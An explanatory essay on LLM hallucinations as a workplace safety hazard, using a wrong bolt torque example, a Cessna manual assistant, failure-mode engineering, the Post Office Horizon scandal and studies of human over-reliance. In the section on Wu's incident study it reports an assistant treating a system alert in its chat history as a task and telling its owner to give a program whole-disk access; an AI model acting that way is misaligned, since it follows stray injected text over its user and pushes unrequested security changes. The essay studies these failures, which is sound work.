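# Hallucination in AI assistants as a workplace safety problem: plausible errors that users fail to detect

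## What is a hallucination, and how else do computer systems fail?

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes an answer by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. An LLM assistant is a product that uses such a model to answer questions or draft work for a person. Some of its answers are false, and a false answer often reads just like a true one. Researchers call these false answers hallucinations. Firms have begun using LLM assistants in factories and workshops, where a worker who acts on a false answer can get hurt or hurt people who later rely on the work.

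Suppose a maintenance technician needs the tightening torque for a bolt, which is the twisting force to apply with the wrench. The technician types the part number into an old lookup program, which shows "part not found". The job stops while the technician fetches the printed manual or asks a colleague. Now suppose the technician asks an LLM assistant instead, and it returns a well-worded instruction to clean the threads and then tighten the bolt to 65 newton metres. The manual's figure is 45, but the technician sets the wrench to 65 and tightens the bolt.

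No later step in the job is sure to expose the mistake. *Enhancing performance in bolt torque tightening using a connected torque wrench* (2025) describes the conventional procedure, in which the operator reads the torque value from the instructions, sets it on the wrench by hand, tightens the bolt, and writes down the values applied. If the instructions wrongly give 65, the wrench is set to 65 and delivers 65, and the record matches the instructions. A robot would not catch the mistake either. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) calls secure tightening essential to prevent catastrophic failures, but the controller it describes turns the bolt until the measured torque reaches the target it was given.

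### How a language model writes a sentence

The model works on tokens, which are short words or parts of words. Given a text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one of the more probable tokens, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers train the model by running it over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that the tokens that actually came next become more probable.

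No step in this loop has to check a fact. Suppose the answer so far ends with "tighten to". A number must come next, because numbers follow those words in maintenance texts. If the training text or a manual page available to the assistant contains the torque for this bolt, the software may give the right number most of the probability. Otherwise it spreads the probability over the usual figures for bolts of that size, say 40, 45, 50 and 65, and picks one. The rest of the sentence reads equally well either way, because thousands of documents show how to word a torque instruction, even if perhaps only one contains the torque for this bolt.

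A model can give a false answer even when there is no gap in its training text. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model that names Toronto as the capital of Canada because "Canada" and "Toronto" occur together far more often than "Canada" and "Ottawa". Current models are unlikely to make that mistake, but they could make a similar one about a rare part whose number resembles that of a common part.

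Training a model to predict the next word does penalise it for giving a low probability to a figure that appears in the training text. *Caveat Lector* (2024), on language models in legal practice, therefore slightly overstates the case when it argues that such a model cannot be "wrong" as long as its text is plausible. But one figure has little effect on training compared with all the ordinary words around it. Later stages of training can also favour a confident manner, because human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

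A real maintenance assistant gave both kinds of answer. Ha, Islam and colleagues (2026) built it for the 961-page manual of the Cessna 172, a light aircraft, and describe it in *Reducing Technician Search Burden*. A search program picks the five pages that best match a question and passes them to GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, which writes the answer. When asked for the torque range for a half-inch tubing fitting, the assistant correctly answered 450 to 500 inch-pounds (about 51 to 56 newton metres) and cited Table 205.

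Another question was how to remove a VHF radio antenna. The procedure is on page 337, but the search program missed that page and supplied five others, including page 338, which has only a diagram. GPT-4.1 still wrote a five-step procedure, with a reference to Figure 203. It omitted the manual's first step, setting the master switch to OFF, and started with the coaxial connector, which comes after the screws are removed in the manual. The earlier answer cites a table number and this one cites a figure number, and a technician reading both could not tell from the wording which was correct. In tests on 400 questions, the search program found about 93% of the pages it needed, so this kind of miss was uncommon but not extremely rare.

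### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as if it were true. An unsupported statement counts even if it happens to be correct. If the assistant had guessed 45 newton metres, with no page or memory of the figure to support it, the bolt would be safe only by luck, and the next bolt might not be. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, starts from a narrower definition, "plausible yet nonfactual content", which would exclude the correct guess. Kernan Freire, Foosherian and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Cognitive Assistants in Factories*, take the stricter view for high-stakes work, where they think every output should be verifiable.

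Researchers also classify hallucinations by what they conflict with. A factuality error conflicts with facts about the world, such as a model's claim that Titan and Europa are moons of Mars. A faithfulness error conflicts with a document that the user or the assistant supplied. In Cossio's example, an article reports that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a summary of the article reports that the regulator rejected it.

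An answer can be faithful to its source but factually wrong, as when an assistant copies a misprinted torque from a manual. An assistant that ignores the misprint and gives the correct torque is unfaithful to the manual. The technician ultimately needs the correct torque, but faithfulness is much easier to check because the technician can compare the answer with the manual.

Omission is another kind of failure. *AI Language Models Could Both Help and Harm Equity in Marine Policymaking* (2024), which examines a question-answering bot for a marine treaty, separates hallucinations from cases where the bot misses a piece of information, for instance because its search step failed to retrieve the relevant passage. Every sentence in such an answer may be true. The Cessna answer both invented an order of steps and left out the master switch. The omission may well be harder to notice, because it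 leaves no false sentence for the reader to doubt. The boundary between the two is not settled, since Cossio counts some omissions from a supplied document as hallucinations.

Kernan Freire and colleagues point out that "hallucination" suggests a change in perceptual experience, which language models do not have, and they keep the word only because everyone uses it. Some writers prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for false memories that a patient produces to fill a gap, without intending to deceive. That term fits the antenna case, where the assistant produced a procedure in place of a missing page. It fits the Toronto case less well, because the problem there is a strong wrong association rather than a gap.

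The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue for the term "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk produced without regard to its truth. The term applies as much to the correct torque figure as to the wrong one. It fits the loop described above, but it fits less well with evidence that models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews this evidence. Larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which means their stated confidence roughly matches their accuracy. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A technician who sees only a fluent sentence gets no benefit from such signals.

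### How rule-based systems fail

A rule-based system is a program that gives only the outputs its authors wrote rules or table entries for. The torque lookup is about the simplest kind. It looks for the part number in a table and prints the matching figure, or a prewritten message if there is no match. More complex systems chain many rules together. *Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (Kernan Freire, He and colleagues, 2024) traces today's factory assistants back to Dendral and MYCIN, programs of the 1970s that answered questions in one specialist field using rules defined by experts.

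A rule-based system typically fails because nobody entered the part or no rule covers the way the user phrased the question. The system's narrowness makes these failures visible but also frequent. Factory representatives who tried an LLM assistant in the 2023 study liked it partly because it coped with poorly phrased questions that older systems commonly failed to handle.

Rule-based systems can also fail without any visible sign. If a table contains a wrong or outdated figure, the program will print it without a warning. One operator in the 2024 factory study said the plant's standard working instructions dated from 2003 or 2004.

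Printed manuals, the source of such tables, also contain errors. Rogers, Hamblin and Chaparro (2008), in *Classification and Analysis of Errors Reported in Aircraft Maintenance Manuals*, analysed 879 requests for changes to the manuals of four aircraft manufacturers. On average across the manufacturers, about 10.5% of requests concerned incorrect information. They also describe a fatal crash of a Beechcraft 1900D whose elevator trim worked in reverse because mechanics had replaced a trim cable improperly. US investigators listed the manufacturer's erroneous drawing of the trim drum among the contributing factors.

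Both traditional software and language models can contain hidden errors, but the errors behave differently. A wrong table entry gives the same wrong value to everyone who looks it up, and once somebody finds it, one correction removes it permanently. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) explains that engineers can verify the rules of traditional software deterministically, whereas a language model learns its behaviour from data. A hallucinated torque value may change with the phrasing of the question or the random choice of a token, and there is no table entry to correct.

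### Signalled and unsignalled failures

Dependability engineers had terms for this kind of failure long before LLMs. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a service failure as any departure from correct service. A failure is signalled if a detection mechanism notices it and warns the user, and unsignalled if the user gets no warning. The detection mechanism can also go wrong, either by missing a failure or by raising a false alarm.

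"Part not found" is a signalled failure if the part should be in the table. The figure of 65 newton metres is an unsignalled failure, specifically a content failure, because the answer arrives on time and properly formed but the information in it is wrong. To signal it, the assistant would need a component that compares the figure with the manual.

An LLM assistant can also signal a failure by abstaining, which means declining to answer, for instance by replying "I don't know". In the antenna case, it would have been correct to reply that the supplied pages did not contain the procedure. An abstention amounts to a false alarm when the model would have answered the question correctly.

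Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-stop if, to an acceptable extent, it fails only by halting. A lookup program with an accurate table comes close. They reserve "fail-safe" for a system whose failures are all minor, meaning that the harm is similar in size to the benefit of correct service. A system that halts is not automatically safe, because someone may need its answer in an emergency.

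Their term "silent failure" is easy to confuse with "silent error". In a silent failure, the system delivers nothing at all, and a user will usually notice a blank screen. A silent error is a wrong output that carries no sign of being wrong. Its opposite is a visible failure, such as an error message, a blank result, a failed test or an absurd answer. A failure can be visible even if the system gives no warning. If the assistant had returned 6,500 newton metres for a small bolt, no mechanism would have flagged it, but almost any mechanic would have seen that it was wrong. Whether 65 looks odd depends on the reader, since a mechanic with twenty years on the same engine might question it where an apprentice would not.

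### The claim in four premises

Four premises underlie the claim that such errors can endanger a worker, and the people who depend on the work, more than the obvious failures of a rule-based system can.

1. The wrong answers of an LLM assistant often look like its correct ones.
2. People often miss them.
3. A missed error costs more than a visible failure.
4. No method removes the errors completely.

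The Cessna case shows that the resemblance occurs, but not how often, or how a mechanic at the aircraft would have judged the answer.

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the person using the system notices. A missed error is a wrong output that the person accepts and uses. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are wrong. If its users have a catch rate of 60%, 8 missed errors go into their work. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output that one could have rejected. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. Psychologists studied this bias well before chatbots existed.

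In the bolt example, a visible failure seems less harmful than a plausible wrong answer, which may lead to a bolt that gives way in service. This assumes that the technician who reads "part not found" then checks the manual. Rogers and colleagues cite a survey of Australian maintenance technicians in which 60% reported having carried on with an unfamiliar task without being sure they were doing it correctly. A technician who guesses after a visible failure can over-tighten the bolt too.

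Cossio outlines proofs that hallucination cannot be removed completely, because any computable language model must hallucinate on some inputs. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the problem to training and tests that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, which people could change. An employer can tolerate hallucinations on some inputs if those inputs rarely come up. So even if all four premises are true, the comparison still depends on how often each system fails, which none of them covers. An assistant that gave one wrong torque value in a million answers might well be safer than a lookup program that returned nothing every morning and left a hurried technician to guess.

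## Why can an unnoticed error be worse than an obvious failure?

A visible failure costs time. The technician who reads "part not found" walks to the shelf, finds the torque in the printed manual and tightens the bolt ten minutes later than planned. A missed error costs whatever the wrong torque goes on to do, which may be nothing at all, or a morning of rework, or an accident. To compare two tools, one has to put both kinds of cost into one sum:

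Expected harm = (uses × error rate × share missed × cost of a missed error) + (uses × error rate × share noticed × cost of a noticed failure)

The first bracket covers errors that get into the work, and the second covers the delay caused by failures that people notice. A tool with a lower error rate can still be worse overall because its users may miss a much larger share of its errors.

### An invented comparison

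The figures in this example are invented. A rule-based tool and an LLM assistant each answer 1,000 queries, and every failure that a user notices takes up ten minutes.

| Per 1,000 queries (invented) | Rule-based tool | LLM assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Failures or errors | 100 | 30 |
| Noticed | 95 | 12 |
| Missed | 5 | 18 |
| Delay from noticed failures | 950 minutes | 120 minutes |

Let C be the average number of minutes lost to a missed error. Users then lose 950 + 5C minutes with the rule-based tool and 120 + 18C with the LLM assistant. The totals are equal when 13C = 830, or when C is about 64 minutes. If a missed error takes up half an hour, users lose less time with the LLM assistant, at 660 minutes against 1,100. If it causes eight hours of rework, the rule-based tool is safer even though it fails more than three times as often, because users lose 3,350 minutes with it and 8,760 with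 the LLM assistant.

In maintenance work, an error can easily waste more than 64 minutes. A mechanic who notices the wrong torque while still holding the wrench loses less than that, but one who has to reopen the same panel the next week probably loses more. An injury is hard to measure in minutes, but any sensible conversion would put it far above 64.

The break-even point depends on the assumptions. At a remote site where fetching the right figure takes an hour, it rises to more than six hours, which makes the LLM assistant look much better. Users now notice 12 of the assistant's 30 errors, or 40%. If they noticed 25, 5 errors would go unnoticed with either tool, and the assistant would be the better choice at any value of C. Cutting its errors from 30 to 8 per 1,000 would have much the same effect, even if users still noticed only 40% of them.

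The calculation also assumes that people respond sensibly to a visible failure. Suppose that in 5 of the 95 noticed failures, the technician skips the manual and guesses wrong. The rule-based tool then has 90 delays and 10 serious errors, and the break-even point rises to about 98 minutes. If technicians guessed wrong in 13 of the 95 cases, roughly one in seven, the rule-based tool would lose its advantage entirely.

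The sum leaves out the time that correct answers save and the time people spend checking them. Either can change the conclusion, and the time spent checking changes as an assistant becomes more accurate.

### Scoring failures by how easily people detect them

Engineers often make this kind of comparison without knowing the costs. They use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a procedure for listing the ways a product or process can fail and deciding which to deal with first. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* describes how a multidisciplinary team picks a process, usually a high-risk one, and draws it as a flowchart. The team then identifies possible failures, with their causes and effects, and scores each failure for severity, probability and detectability, usually from 1 to 10.

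Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number. *RPNs*, a help page from the engineering software company PTC, gives the range of this number as 1 to 1,000, with a score of 10 on each scale for the most severe, most frequent or least detected failures. A higher detection score therefore means that a failure is less likely to be detected. In the simple version in O'Reilly's *FMEA Severity, Occurrence, Detection Tables*, a failure that people always detect scores 1, one they detect half the time scores 5, and one they never detect scores 10.

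The two invented tools can go through the same procedure. One occurrence scale in a University of Idaho handout gives 8 to a failure that happens once in 5 events, 7 to once in 25 and 6 to once in 100. The rule-based tool fails once in 10 queries, closest to an 8, and the LLM assistant errs once in 33, closest to a 7. Both get a severity score of 8, which stands for a major injury in the handout, because the worst outcome in either case is a badly tightened bolt. For detection, 2 seems fair for the rule-based tool and 6 for the assistant. Multiplying severity, occurrence and detection gives 8 × 8 × 2 = 128 for the rule-based tool and 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 for the assistant, so the team would deal with the assistant first.

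The scores are ranks with uneven steps between them, so 336 can't be read as "2.6 times the risk". Multiplication can also give very different failures the same number. A deadly but rare failure (10 × 2 × 5) and a trivial but constant one (2 × 10 × 5) both come to 100. According to Reliamag's *How to Perform FMEA*, the car industry's joint AIAG-VDA handbook of 2019 replaced multiplication with lookup tables of "action priority" because of such mathematical problems.

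The engineer Paul Palady rejects the detection score. PTC's *Risk Levels* summarises his argument that teams should rank failures only by severity and occurrence, because detection is reactive. That would reverse the order of the two tools, because their failures are equally severe and the rule-based tool fails more often. Palady's advice suits a designer who can remove the cause of a failure. A workshop that buys an LLM assistant cannot retrain the model, and how well its staff detect errors is one of the few things it can still influence. Leaving detection out would also wrongly treat "part not found" and a false answer of 65 newton metres as the same event.

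### Why engineers prefer systems that stop

A fail-stop system fails only by halting, so each failure causes a known delay instead of an unknown and possibly much larger loss. The halt also shows when and where something went wrong. If a mechanic tightens a bolt incorrectly and doesn't notice, the work continues, and the mechanic may tighten thirty more bolts or close a panel over the bad one before anyone finds out. Halting is preferable only where a pause is safe, as it usually is for a mechanic at a bench.

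An LLM that writes code sometimes calls a function that does not exist. Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, argues that these errors do little harm because the program stops with an error message as soon as someone runs it. In many languages, though, the program stops only when it reaches the faulty line, so an error in a rarely used part can stay hidden for longer. Willison worries much more about code that runs but does the wrong thing, because LLM code tends to have good variable names and convincing comments whether or not it works. Errors in prose, such as a false torque instruction, don't trigger an error message at all.

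Krycho, in *Yes, Hallucinations are the "Least Dangerous"—Exactly*, accepts the ranking but finds it less reassuring. He argues that a model that gets something as basic as the existence of a function wrong will get subtler things wrong too, so a programmer has good reason to lose confidence after the first crash. Neither writer offers counts, and the two positions are compatible, since a crash can be harmless in itself and still be a warning. But such warnings may be getting rarer. Willison notes that many coding assistants now run their own code and repair crashes before the user sees them. This removes the visible failures but not necessarily the silent errors, and the programmer loses the evidence that Krycho relies on.

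### Conventional software also fails silently

The comparison so far has favored the rule-based tool by assuming that 95% of its failures are obvious. In real conventional software, the share is often much lower.

The British Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in about September 1999. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Introduction* (2025) found that bugs sometimes made branch accounts show losses that had never happened. A false shortfall looked the same as a real one. The Post Office held branch managers liable for the missing money and prosecuted some of them for theft, false accounting or fraud. Many hundreds of people were wrongly convicted, and many thousands were held responsible for losses that did not exist. The Independent reported that 59 people told the inquiry these experiences had led them to contemplate suicide. The Post Office's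 *We apologise unreservedly* puts the redress at over £1.2 billion for 9,100 people, an average of more than £130,000.

Some people did notice the errors in Horizon. Postmasters began complaining almost as soon as the system arrived, and some employees of its supplier, Fujitsu, knew about the false losses before the rollout, but the Post Office maintained that the data was reliable. An error therefore counts as noticed only if the person who notices it can get somebody to act. The law made that harder. *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a UK government consultation, describes a presumption in England and Wales that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The presumption still stood in March 2026, when Baroness Kidron objected in the House of Lords to keeping it at a time when AI hallucinations are common (Parallel Parliament,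 *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

Better numbers come from medicine, where most modern electrocardiogram machines print a computer's interpretation next to the heartbeat trace. In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019) rechecked 988 traces from Swedish primary care on which the computer had reported one of these two rhythm disorders. The computer was wrong in 89 cases, or 9%. The researchers found the doctor's own interpretation in 77 of those cases, and in 36 (47%) the doctor had accepted the computer's error. Twelve patients started unnecessary anticoagulant drugs, which prevent strokes but increase the risk of bleeding. None of the twelve had a major bleed on record, and five later received the correct diagnosis.

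At those rates, 1,000 such readings would contain about 90 errors, and doctors would miss about 42 of them. That is more than twice as many missed errors as in the hypothetical LLM assistant example. The Swedish study started from positive reports, so it also leaves out traces on which the computer overlooked a disorder. In *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025) counted both overlooked and falsely reported abnormalities in 526 patients. They found the two about equally common and judged about 39% of the automatic interpretations incorrect. This error rate is higher than the Swedish study's partly because they covered many more diagnoses.

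A tool that makes silent errors can still do more good than harm. Lindow and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Tsai and colleagues in which junior hospital doctors read ECG traces with and without the computer's interpretation. When the computer was right, its help raised the share of correct readings from 53% to 68%. When it was wrong, it lowered the share from 57% to 48%. If every misreading mattered equally, a gain of 15 points and a loss of 9 would mean that the computer helped overall as long as it was wrong in fewer than five cases in eight. Some misreadings matter more than others, so the calculation also has to include the harm a missed error causes.

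A tool can also mislead by leaving something out. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software for mammography marks possible abnormalities on breast X-rays. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 experienced readers 60 cases, half of them cancers, with the software's marks. The researchers had deliberately chosen many cancers that the software had missed. When it had put no mark at all on a cancer, the readers correctly decided to call the patient back only 21% of the time. A second group of 19 readers, who saw the same X-rays without the software, did so 46% of the time.

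Some of those cancers were probably invisible on an X-ray. Without the six most doubtful cases, the figures were 33% and 54%, so a large gap remained. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they designed the second study only after seeing the surprising results of the first. The unusual mix of cases may also have affected the readers' behaviour. Still, the direction of the result fits later work. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) describes a rise in both missed cancers and false alarms when such software fails. When the software misses a cancer, it leaves the X-ray unmarked, just as it correctly does for a healthy breast. The missing master switch in the Cessna answer was hard to notice for the same reason.

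Rule-based systems can also fail silently, so it is too simple to contrast their visible failures with the silent failures of LLM assistants. A lookup program may print "part not found," but an accounting system may print a false balance. An employer who wants to know whether an LLM assistant is safer than an older system has to ask how that particular system fails.

### What is different about a language model's errors

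The first remaining difference between the electrocardiogram software and an LLM assistant is the range of questions each handles. The software only interprets heartbeats, so researchers can measure which diagnoses it gets wrong most often. In the Swedish study, it was wrong in 34% of its reports of atrial flutter but 7% of its reports of atrial fibrillation. A clinic that knew this could send every report of flutter to a cardiologist. In the nine cases where a primary care doctor did consult one, the cardiologist corrected the diagnosis every time. An LLM assistant accepts any question a technician can type, about torques, sealants, wiring or shift rules, so nobody can draw up a comparable list of its likely errors in advance.

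The errors may also occur where people do not expect them. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that human errors cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge and increase with fatigue. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. Workplaces have built their checks around these patterns, so an apprentice's work gets a second look when a veteran's may not. Schneier and Sanders argue that LLM errors are spread more evenly across subjects and come with the same confidence as correct answers.

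Schneier and Sanders give no measurements, and "evenly" is probably too strong, because a model is more likely to be wrong about a rare part than a common one. But a technician cannot tell which parts were rare in the training text. Twenty correct answers about an engine are weak evidence that the next one is correct if it concerns an obscure fitting. The essay also lists ways in which models resemble people, such as being sensitive to how a question is worded.

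A wrong table entry can damage a whole fleet, but once someone finds it, the workshop knows which jobs to inspect. If an assistant's answers to the same question vary, fewer bolts may be wrong, but they are harder to find unless the workshop has kept every answer. The variation also means that asking again can expose a guess, and Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same thing repeatedly in slightly different ways.

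Errors can vary in size as well as content. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) tested this with a 2016 statistics competition. Teams of PhD-level statisticians had each written one script to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 partly simulated datasets, for which the organisers knew the true answers. The researchers gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the same instructions twenty separate times and ran each script it produced.

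Three scripts visibly failed because they did not run. Eight performed about as well as the middle of the human field. Five ran to completion but gave catastrophically wrong estimates, and in two of those the typical error exceeded 100 billion standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely the outcomes vary, and statisticians conventionally call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large. The remaining four scripts fell in between. The wrong estimates came from subtle mistakes in the code, such as reweighting the sample incorrectly. All eight good scripts used an existing software package for the difficult part, while the worst ones tried to write the statistical method from scratch.

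Any statistician who looked at an error of 100 billion standard deviations would see that it was absurd and reject it. The script whose output was too low by 2.8 standard deviations on average may be more dangerous in practice. That error is far bigger than a large effect, but a hurried reader might accept a number of that size.

Even the absurd errors may have been easy to miss. In the worst script, the average error was about 2.6 billion standard deviations, while the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was about 219 billion, or 83 times as large. If a single dataset out of 7,700 had caused the entire error, the ratio would have been 88, the square root of 7,700. This suggests that a handful of datasets caused nearly all of the error, although positive and negative errors that cancelled out could produce a similar ratio. If only a handful were responsible,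 a person who spot-checked twenty results would probably have seen nothing strange.

The comparison somewhat favors the human teams, because they chose to submit finished work, while the model's scripts were first attempts. Running each script once would have exposed the three that crashed. OpenAI has also released stronger models since. The spread is still striking because all twenty scripts came from the same model and instructions.

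Rare large errors also make it hard to estimate the average time lost to a missed error. Suppose 17 of the invented assistant's 18 missed errors waste ten minutes each and the other wastes 20 hours. The average is 76 minutes, above the break-even point of 64 minutes. A workshop that had so far encountered only the 17 small errors would estimate the average at ten minutes and conclude that the LLM assistant was clearly the better tool.

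### How a visible failure can become a silent one

The sum counts visible failures and silent errors separately, but an LLM can turn a visible failure into a silent error. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner. In each incident, something had failed while every automatic check reported no problem. In four, the system turned an internal fault into a believable false report, which Wu calls a "fail-plausible" failure.

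One such failure began when a malformed character in text the system had collected cut short a request to a language model. The request returned an ordinary error message, "HTTP Error 400". At this point, anyone reading the logs could see the failure. But a badly designed logging function sent error messages down the same channel as the data, and the next step stored them as summaries of the owner's notes. Another call to a language model, meant to find connections between the summaries, produced a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a company that hosts AI models. The system delivered this to the owner as a routine digest. The most important fix changed a single command so that error messages no longer entered the data.

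In another incident, a monitoring program posted a system alert into the chat history. Thirty-six minutes later the owner asked an unrelated question about software design. The assistant replied that it had received a follow-up task from the alert, and told the owner to give a background program access to the whole disk. A worker who followed that instruction would have changed a security setting for no valid reason.

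A person reading the output found about 70% of the 22 failures. The system's 4,286 automated tests found almost none, partly because a fault that a test catches never becomes a silent incident. The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days, and Wu estimates that detecting them took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing them. If the harm from a missed error grows with every day of further work, that delay could matter more than the original mistake.

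Language models did not cause all the failures Wu recorded. In the 60-day failure, the operating system had been blocking a backup job. One of the four false reports came from a conventional script that filled a weekly review with leftover headings after a call to the model failed, then recorded the job as a success. The study covers one system with one unusually attentive owner, and an AI assistant helped classify the incidents and draft the paper. Because Wu selected only silent failures, the 22 incidents cannot show how often failures in such systems are silent.

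The Hugging Face case nevertheless shows a mechanism that could easily occur in a workshop. An employer might keep the old torque lookup program and put an LLM assistant in front of it, so that technicians can ask questions in their own words. When a part is absent from the table, the program still returns "part not found", but to the language model rather than to the technician. A well-built assistant would pass the message on, but a poorly built one might bury it among other text and let the model write "tighten to 65 newton metres", and the technician would never learn that the lookup had failed.

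## Why do people miss confident errors?

A technician who reads "tighten to 65 newton metres" can still doubt the answer and check the manual. Whether the technician does so depends on how the answer reads, what the technician already knows about the bolt, how long a check takes, and how accurate the assistant's earlier answers seemed. Researchers have studied all four influences, though mostly with students and online volunteers rather than technicians, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

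### Easy reading feels like truth

People treat processing fluency, the ease with which they take in information, as a clue to whether the information is true. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stand out against white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students more often judged a statement true when its colour made it easy to read.

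People have some reason to treat ease of understanding as a sign of truth. Familiar statements are easier to take in than new ones, and a statement someone has heard many times is probably true more often than one somebody has just made up. But people notice the ease more readily than its cause. Once readers realise that a text is hard to read only because of a bad print font, the difficulty stops affecting their judgement.

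The colour effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. Dechêne and colleagues pooled 70 studies and found that repeating a statement has an effect of about 0.49, though *Processing of veracity cues* notes that researchers have studied repetition far more than legibility. Colour alone is unlikely to persuade a technician to accept a wrong torque value. But familiar combinations of words also make a text easier to process, and a language model should produce many of them because it works by choosing likely continuations.

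The experiment in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) fits this account. Participants revised scientific abstracts drafted by either a person or an AI system. Those who started from an AI draft felt more confident in their edits, and most of the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how readable participants found the draft. But when participants did not know who had written the draft, reviewers accepted the revised AI and human abstracts about equally often.

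### The missing signs of careless work

People who write about something they do not understand usually leave signs, such as hesitation, vague phrases, clumsy grammar or the wrong technical term, which prompt a supervisor to check the report more carefully. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) explains that polished prose could distinguish experts from other writers only while it was hard to produce, and LLMs have made it almost effortless. In its experiment, users who had no other cue gave fluent hallucinations an average score of 6.28 and true text 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment was small, so it may have missed a real difference.

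A larger experiment did find that people rated hallucinations as less accurate than true answers. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 US adults answers to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some answers were true, some were hallucinations, and in most groups a few were refusals. The average ratings for true answers and hallucinations differed by about 0.8 points on a five-point scale. People therefore have some sense of which answers are wrong, at least on general knowledge and when asked to rate each answer's accuracy. With a gap of that size, many hallucinations could still look as good as a true answer.

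Warnings can also disappear before they reach the reader. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) reports an experiment in which two texts about artificial sweeteners, one cautious and one assertive, passed through a chain of about a hundred exchanges between AI systems. Readers found the final version of each text more credible than the original, although this did not seem to influence their practical decisions to the same extent. The cautious text had also lost some of its hedging. Few workplaces have chains that long, but an assistant that summarises another system's summary could drop a "check this before use" warning in the same way.

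Without the old signs, readers may judge answers by worse ones. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators judged the answers of four chatbots over three rounds of questions. They tended to reward long answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant. One evaluator complained that an answer named only one public health problem at the 2024 Olympics, although the question had asked for one.

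The last round included questions about things that do not exist. When asked what had changed in a fictitious UNESCO charter on AI education, Google's Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, but then listed changes anyway, pieced together from other UNESCO documents. None of the three evaluators objected. A generous reader might call the list useful background, which shows how hard it can be to agree on what counts as an error. The evaluators all belonged to the research team, and the study had no comparison group, so it is more useful for its examples than for measuring how often people are fooled.

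### How sure the model is and how sure it sounds

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well a model's wording conveys its internal uncertainty. They recorded the probability that a model assigned to its chosen answer, then had the model explain that answer. Participants read the question and the explanation, but not the probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The experiments involved 301 people and three models: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

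On multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities were higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen incorrect one about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' confidence estimates were higher for the correct answer only 59% or 60% of the time, and guessing would achieve 50%. The models therefore had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached the participants.

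The overestimate would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Today's models would do much better on such questions. This objection applies less to the comparison of right with wrong answers, which does not depend on how many of each there are.

In a further experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. The phrase "I am not sure" lowered participants' confidence, and "I am sure" raised it. Longer explanations also made participants more confident but did not help them judge which answers were correct. With long explanations, they ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 54% of the time, compared with 57% when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

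*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a less simple relationship with length. The researchers gave 24 professionals 15 reasoning problems, each with an answer from GPT-5, and asked whether each answer was correct. They had planted an error in seven of the answers.

| Length of the answer | Judged rightly when the answer was correct | Judged rightly when the answer was wrong | 95% interval for wrong answers |
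|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 71% | 25% | 13–42% |
| Medium | 81% | 54% | 36–71% |
| Long | 79% | 31% | 17–49% |

Participants did worse on short and long wrong answers than the 50% they would have scored by guessing. They mostly agreed with whatever the answer concluded. The advantage of medium length is much less certain. The intervals overlap, and with only seven wrong answers, each of the three lengths had just two or three, so the medium ones may have contained errors that were easier to spot.

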